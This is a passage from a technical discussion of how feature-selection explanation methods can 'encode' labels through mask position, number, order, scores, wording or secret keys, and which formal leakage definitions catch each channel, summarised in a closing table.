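Suppose the trained predictor is badly wrong about the noise. It assigns probability 1 to label 1 whenever it receives only the first feature, and probability 1 to label 0 whenever it receives only the fourth. A selector could then calculate the exclusive-or itself and show the first feature when the answer is 1 and the fourth when it is 0. Every prediction would be correct, and the EVAL-X score would be ln 1 = 0, the highest possible. With the right probabilities, the score would be −0.693, the same as for guessing.

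Such an extreme error is unlikely with four features, because each of the 16 possible masks would appear often in training. It is easier to imagine with images. If a coin toss decides whether to keep each of 784 pixels, a training mask keeps about 392 of them and almost never fewer than 300. The predictor then has to extrapolate when an explanation shows only a few dozen pixels. Ellinson and colleagues suggest that this mismatch explains why REAL-X predicts poorly when its explanations are very small.

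A selector trained against such a predictor will also tend to exploit its errors, because any mask that happens to produce the right answer raises the score. This may be why REAL-X's accuracy on the digits fell from 93.8% to 86.7% under a separate predictor. Both predictors were trained on random masks, so a learned code cannot explain the drop, but the selector had adapted to the errors of only one.

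An explanation that scores higher than the full input is a warning sign, because this cannot happen when the probabilities are correct. Puli and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on retinal photographs where it happened. They propose better-calibrated predictors as one remedy.

In the exclusive-or example, STRIPE-X would still penalize the selector if the classifier were accurate. Given only the noise, the classifier would assign a probability of 0.5 to the selector having chosen the first feature. Given also that the label is 1, it would assign a probability of 1. The divergence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and it is the same for the fourth feature. Even with the faulty predictor, the STRIPE-X score would be 0 − 20 × 0.693, or about −13.9. The selector would keep its perfect score only if the classifier also failed to detect any link between the label and the selection.

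## Which hiding channels the definitions catch

The definitions of label leakage (equivalently, encoding) and feature leakage both compare what a user can infer from the displayed values alone with what the user can infer from the values and the mask together. They therefore cover any signal a user could work out from the mask, but not signals sent another way, such as through the order in which a screen lists the features.

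### Position, number and combination

The pneumonia rule and the one-pixel digits signal the label by position, and both definitions count them as leaks.

A selector can also use the number of features it shows. Take a label with four equally likely classes, numbered 0 to 3, which the full input determines, and add three fair bits that have nothing to do with it. To signal class k, the selector shows the first k of these bits. For an input in class 2, the user might see a 0 and a 1. Those values leave every class at probability 1/4, but the explanation makes class 2 certain. The formula for the gap gives

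(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 0) = 3/4

The explanation also changes the probabilities of the hidden features that determine the class, so there is feature leakage too. An empty explanation indicates class 0, as in the sum-of-two-bits example. Picking the k bits at random would not hide the code, because every mask with two features would still indicate class 2.

Making all explanations the same size prevents a selector from hiding information in the number of features it selects. L2X does this, but Ellinson and colleagues regard its fixed size as a key limitation because different inputs can have different numbers of important features. A varying number is harmless if the displayed values account for it. For example, a selector might always show a, and add an irrelevant bit whenever a is 1. The number of features then reveals a, but the explanation already shows the value of a.

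A selector can encode the label in the combination of features it shows, even when neither the number of features nor the presence of any single one reveals the label. For example, add four irrelevant fair bits, numbered 1 to 4, to the three-bit example. If the label is probably 1, the selector shows either bits 1 and 2 or bits 3 and 4, with equal probability. If the label is probably 0, it shows either bits 1 and 3 or bits 2 and 4, again with equal probability. It always shows two bits, and it shows each bit half the time whichever label is likelier. But knowing which pair was shown is enough to predict the label with 90% accuracy. Both definitions catch this code because they condition on the whole mask.

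A summary of how often each feature appears would miss it. Ellinson and colleagues, for instance, rank 100 genes by their average mask value across breast-cancer samples. This is a sensible way to find genes that matter overall, but the four bits would all get the same average for both labels.

### Outlines

A digital clock forms an 8 by lighting all seven segments, and a 3 by lighting all except the two on the left. Suppose the display shows a 3 or an 8 equally often, and the selector shows the lit segments. When the digit is a 3, the user sees five lit segments. An 8 has the same five lit, so their values alone leave the two digits equally likely. The explanation still makes 3 certain, because the selector would have shown all seven segments for an 8.

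This is a leak under both definitions. A reader can tell from which segments are selected that the left ones are dark, even though the selector never shows them. If the selector always showed one of the left segments, whether lit or dark, there would be no leak.

Whether this is a fault is debatable. Anyone can see a 3 in the five segments without learning a code, provided they assume that every segment outside the selection is dark. If the selector had left out two lit segments to save space, the user would see the same picture, but the digit would be an 8. The evidence for a 3 is that the left segments are dark, and the explanation omits those segments. Handwritten digits pose the same problem. Ellinson and colleagues compared five methods on 3s and 8s, and only Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently highlighted the arcs on the left, which an 8 has and a 3 lacks.

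Rong and colleagues, who measured how much masks alone reveal about an image's class, place the fault in the evaluation instead of the explanation. In tests such as ROAR, which remove the selected pixels and retrain, the information about the class in a filled image splits into three parts:

I(filled image ; class) = I(remaining pixels ; class | mask) + I(mask ; class) − I(mask ; class | filled image)

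In the left-or-right example, where the explanation selects the object, the first term is zero if the background is the same everywhere. The mask determines the class, so with two equally likely classes the second term is 0.693 nats. If the gap is visible after filling, anyone with the filled image knows the mask, so the third term is zero and the filled image fully reveals the class. If the filling hides the gap perfectly, the third term is also 0.693 nats and the total is zero, as it should be.

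Rong and colleagues' example contains no leak under either definition here, although they call the unwanted part "class information leakage". The user sees the object and its location, which are enough to determine the class without information from the mask.

Later evaluation work also treats the mask's outline as a source of error in the test. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes retrained models as exploiting a spurious correlation between mask and label. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a test with Rong and colleagues' filling method because the shape of the removed pixels can leak information.

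Under the definition of encoding, how much an outline matters depends on the pixels inside it. In a cut-out of a cat, the fur and face nearly determine the label, so the outline can add little information. In the clock example, only the outline distinguishes the two digits.

### Order

A selector could instead always show both a and b, but list first the one that the label depends on. The mask never changes, so there is no label leakage or feature leakage, but the order reveals c. If a is 1 and b is 0, the values alone give each label a 50% chance, but a user who knows the rule can predict the label with 90% confidence. Five features can be listed in 120 orders, so their order can carry up to about 6.9 bits.

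Treating the ordered list as the selection fixes this. The test then compares the label's probability given the values with its probability given that the selector produced exactly this list. The example fails because the two probabilities differ.

SUWR, the method that reveals features in rounds, passes it. Oosterhuis and colleagues print the round number on each selected patch of their clothing images, so users see the order. The order adds no information beyond the values shown, because SUWR bases each decision only on values the user ends up seeing. The same holds for the stopping probabilities they display along the way.

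### Importance scores

Many methods score every feature instead of selecting some and excluding the rest. Puli and colleagues apply their definition to these methods by keeping only the highest-scoring features. Whether the resulting explanation encodes can depend on the cutoff.

Shapley values for the three-bit example show this. Take the true probabilities as the model, and average over the features that are unknown. The relevant bit then gets a Shapley value of 0.3 or −0.3, and the irrelevant one 0.1 or −0.1. The bit c gets 0.2 or −0.2 if a and b differ, and 0 if they are equal. Ranked by absolute size:

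- **The top feature** is always the relevant bit, so keeping one feature produces the familiar selector that encodes.
- **The top two** are c and the relevant bit if a and b differ, and a and b if they are equal. This selector does not encode, because the displayed values always give the full prediction. It does have feature leakage. Someone who sees a = 1 and c = 1 can infer that b is 0, since otherwise the selector would have shown b instead of c.

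Scores are a separate hiding channel if the user sees them. Suppose a report always lists a and b with their Shapley values and leaves out c. When a = 1 and b = 0, the scores are 0.3 and −0.1 if c = 1, and 0.1 and −0.3 if c = 0. The values of a and b alone leave the label at 50:50, but the first pair of scores raises the probability that it is 1 to 0.9, and the second lowers it to 0.1. Neither definition detects this channel because the mask is constant.

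Extending the definitions to scores would catch this report but, oddly, would also mean that a heat map laid over a complete image could never encode. The scores are calculated from the image, so an ideal reader of the image would learn nothing new about the label from them. A person who cannot read chest X-rays might still learn the diagnosis from the heat map.

### Repeated explanations and outside knowledge

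Some selectors draw the mask at random, so the same input can produce different explanations on different runs. For example, suppose the label is 1 if two hidden fair bits differ and 0 if they are equal, and the input also has four irrelevant features. The selector picks one of the hidden bits with equal probability. It signals that bit's value by showing irrelevant feature 1 or 2 for the first bit, and 3 or 4 for the second.

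A single explanation reveals one of two hidden bits, which alone gives no information about the label, so there is no label leakage. Both bits together determine the label. Two independent runs reveal both with probability 1/2, and five runs do so with probability 15/16.

Feature leakage is present from the first run, and ruling it out is enough to make repeated runs safe. If the probability of each selection depends only on the values it shows, the probability of a series of independent selections depends only on the values shown across the series, so the user learns nothing beyond those values.

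Running a selector repeatedly on the same input can also magnify a leak that looks small. Suppose the selector shows irrelevant feature r with probability 0.6 if the label is probably 1, and 0.4 otherwise, and shows s the rest of the time. One explanation that shows r raises the probability of a 1 from 0.5 to only 0.58. After a few hundred runs, the proportion of r's reveals which label is likelier, and the probability approaches 0.9 or 0.1. Measuring encoding in single explanations would badly understate what the user can learn from many.

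A user's prior knowledge can have the same effect as a second run. The earlier selector, which showed a and b if they differed and neither if they were equal, has feature leakage but no label leakage. A doctor who gets an empty explanation from it and already knows that a is 1 can infer that b is also 1, which raises the probability that the label is 1 from 0.7 to 0.9. A selector without feature leakage cannot cause this, because its choice gives no information about hidden values. This supports the stricter definition better than the claim that feature leakage implies label leakage, which is false.

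### Free text

Written explanations leave even more room for signals, and neither definition covers such explanations as it stands. For example, a system might comment on every patient whose temperature is above 38°C, writing "fever" if pneumonia is likely and "temperature above 38°C" otherwise. The two phrases mean the same thing in this clinic, but the choice between them reveals whether pneumonia is likely.

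The definitions could be extended using coarsening at random, a condition from the theory of missing data. Let U be the set of inputs for which a statement is true. The wording leaks nothing if the system is equally likely to produce it for every input in U. Here U contains every patient with a temperature above 38°C, and the condition fails because the choice of wording varies among them.

This works for short statements of fact about the input. It is much harder to apply to a paragraph of reasoning, because people would first have to agree on what the paragraph literally asserts. A sentence such as "the film was clearly a disappointment" also states the prediction openly rather than hiding it.

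### Selectors that receive the true label

The selectors discussed so far use only the input. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, study methods whose explanations depend on the class being explained, such as SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM. If that class is the true label, the explanation can contain information that the full input lacks. They call this "label leakage", a narrower meaning than the one Oosterhuis and colleagues gave the term a year later.

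In the paper's example, a patient's discharge summary implies a 55% chance of returning to hospital. The summary includes the phrase "denies chest pain". If the explanation omits "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

They prove that such a method can predict the label better than the full input does. The three bits provide an example. The selector receives the actual label. If the relevant bit matches it, which happens 90% of the time, the selector shows that bit and c. Otherwise it shows nothing. Predicting from the displayed values alone, as EVAL-X does, gives an average score of

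0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.164

The full input scores only −0.325. The selector scores higher by hiding the evidence whenever it is misleading. The proof that EVAL-X is a weak detector of encoding assumes that no selector can score higher than the full input, so it does not hold for selectors of this kind.

Oosterhuis and colleagues' definition of label leakage catches this selector. Given a = 1 and c = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9, and knowing that the selector showed these values raises that probability to 1. There is no feature leakage, because whether the noise flips the label is independent of the hidden bits. So when a selector receives the label, ruling out feature leakage is not enough to prevent label leakage.

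This selector is outside Puli and colleagues' setting, but their formula would work unchanged if E_v, the indicator that the selector chose v, could also depend on the label.

Using the predicted label instead removes the problem of extra information, because the prediction comes from the input. Jethani and colleagues prove that the explanation then cannot outperform the full input on average. It can still make the predicted class look too likely in individual cases. In their example, a model puts a patient's risk of death at 52%, and a clinician has time to read only the highlighted parts of the patient's notes. The clinician could miss the passages that count against the prediction.

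This kind of overconfidence can occur without encoding. If a rule never shows the word "denies", some patients will look too ill, but the probability based on the displayed words will still be right on average across all the patients who share them. A rule encodes if it hides "denies" only when the word contradicts the prediction.

Recent methods still depend on the predicted class. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) score a feature by how common its value is among cases with the same predicted class, minus how common it is among the rest. On the three-bit data, with simple frequencies in place of their density estimates, a and b each score 0.5 if they match the predicted label and −0.5 if they don't, while c scores 0. The top-scoring feature is therefore whichever of a and b matches the likely label, and selecting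 it is a case of encoding.

Li and Ting add that one can substitute the true labels to explain the structure of the data. The top feature is then a or b only if that bit equals the true label. A user who sees a = 1 as the top feature can be certain that the label is 1, although the value alone justifies only 70% confidence. These calculations concern only the top feature, whereas Li and Ting's method scores all the features.

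### Identifiers

A selector that always shows the patient's record number has a constant mask, so it has no leakage of either kind. In a table of 1,000 past patients, the number determines the diagnosis because it identifies a single row. A predictor that had memorised the table would give this explanation a perfect score.

Selecting the record number is not encoding, since the value itself provides the information. It isn't always a bad explanation either, because if a model has memorised its patients, its predictions do depend on the record number. But the explanation shouldn't be expected to hold for new patients, whose numbers the predictor has never received. Puli and colleagues suggest tuning the predictor on held-out data, which would reveal this problem.

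Features that identify individual patients cause a subtler problem for the definitions. Suppose the same table records height and hair colour so precisely that no two patients share a value. Each height in the table then belongs to one patient, so it determines both the diagnosis and what the height-and-hair-colour rule would select. Learning that the rule selected height therefore adds no information about the diagnosis, and the rule passes both tests even though it is the standard example of encoding.

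In the wider population, patients with almost the same height have different diagnoses and get different explanations, so the leak reappears. The probabilities in the definitions must therefore describe a population, or a model that generalises to one, and not the rows of a data set. The two are the same if the data set is the whole population, as in the ten-bit test of Oosterhuis and colleagues.

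### Codes that nobody can read

Both definitions assume a reader who knows the selector's rule and can calculate every probability, but real users often don't know the rule and can't do the calculations. Suppose each record has a fresh random serial number, which the selector always shows. The selector uses a secret cryptographic key to turn that number into a bit that looks random. It then adds one of two irrelevant features, r if the bit equals the likely label and s if it does not. Someone with the key can work out the likely label from this choice, which looks random to everyone else.

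The definitions count this as a leak because the rule includes the key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to describe the difference between the two readers. It fixes a set of prediction rules that a reader can use, and measures uncertainty by the best average score any of them achieves. Usable information is the reduction in that uncertainty, and it equals ordinary mutual information if the set contains every possible rule.

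The selection lowers uncertainty about the label from 0.693 to 0.325 nats for the reader with the key, which amounts to 0.368 nats of usable information. A reader who cannot break the code gets practically none.

The same idea explains the heat map. A heat map computed from a complete X-ray adds no information in the ordinary sense, because the X-ray already contains all of it. But the heat map adds usable information for a person without medical training, who cannot extract that information from the X-ray. The existing definitions can therefore include signals that no user could read and exclude signals that many users would read.

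If a definition based on usable information replaced the formal definitions, the result would depend on the reader, and a selector that passes today could fail once someone learned to decode its selections. Such a definition would also accept explanations that are bad for a different reason. A doctor who is shown height as the reason for a pneumonia diagnosis gets no help from it, whether or not the doctor can decode the selection. The ideal reader is the safer standard for judging a selector, while usable information is better suited to predicting what a particular audience will learn.

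In practice, ENCODE-METER is already a measure of what some reader can use, because its estimate depends on what a trained classifier can detect.

### Misleading features

An explanation can also mislead without hiding anything. Suppose a hospital sends patients with suspected pneumonia to ward 7, and the selector always shows the ward. The ward predicts the diagnosis well and the mask is constant, so there is no leakage. But a reader could wrongly conclude that the ward causes pneumonia.

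*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses a broader term for such failures, borrowed from earlier work. An explanation is "socially misaligned" if it communicates a different kind of information from what people expect. Encoding fits this description because users expect the evidence to be in the values. The term also covers faults unrelated to the selection.

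One example is a model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, one replaces it with a mask symbol and sees how the output changes. The model never received that symbol in training, so its output for the symbol, and therefore the importance score, depends largely on its random starting weights and other arbitrary settings. The proposed remedy is to train models on masked inputs as well as complete ones, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six data sets.

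It makes sense to keep these faults separate from encoding, which depends only on the joint distribution of inputs, labels and selections. Whether the ward is a misleading feature depends on the question being asked. It is a poor answer to what causes pneumonia, but the right answer to what a particular model relies on, if that model uses the ward.

### The verdicts

The table applies both definitions to the examples. "If extended" means the definition catches the leak only if extended to cover everything the user sees, including order, scores, wording and repeated explanations.

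| Channel | Example | Label leakage (encoding) | Feature leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Height for pneumonia, hair colour for a cold | Yes | Yes |
| Number of features | The first k irrelevant bits for class k | Yes | Yes |
| Combination of features | Different pairs of irrelevant bits for each label | Yes | Yes |
| Outline | Only the lit segments of a 3 | Yes, but disputed | Yes, but disputed |
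| Order | Always a and b, with the relevant bit first | If extended | If extended |
| Importance scores | Always a and b, with their Shapley values | If extended | If extended |
| Repeated explanations | One of two hidden bits revealed in each run | If extended | Yes |
| Outside knowledge | Nothing shown if a and b are equal | No | Yes |
| Free text | Two phrases for the same temperature | If extended | If extended |
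| True label | Evidence hidden if it contradicts the label | Yes for Oosterhuis and colleagues; outside Puli and colleagues' setting | No |
| Identifier | Always the record number | No | No |
| Position, judged within a table of unique values | Precise height or hair colour | No | No |
| Secret code | r or s, depending on a cryptographic key | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading feature | Always the hospital ward | No | No |
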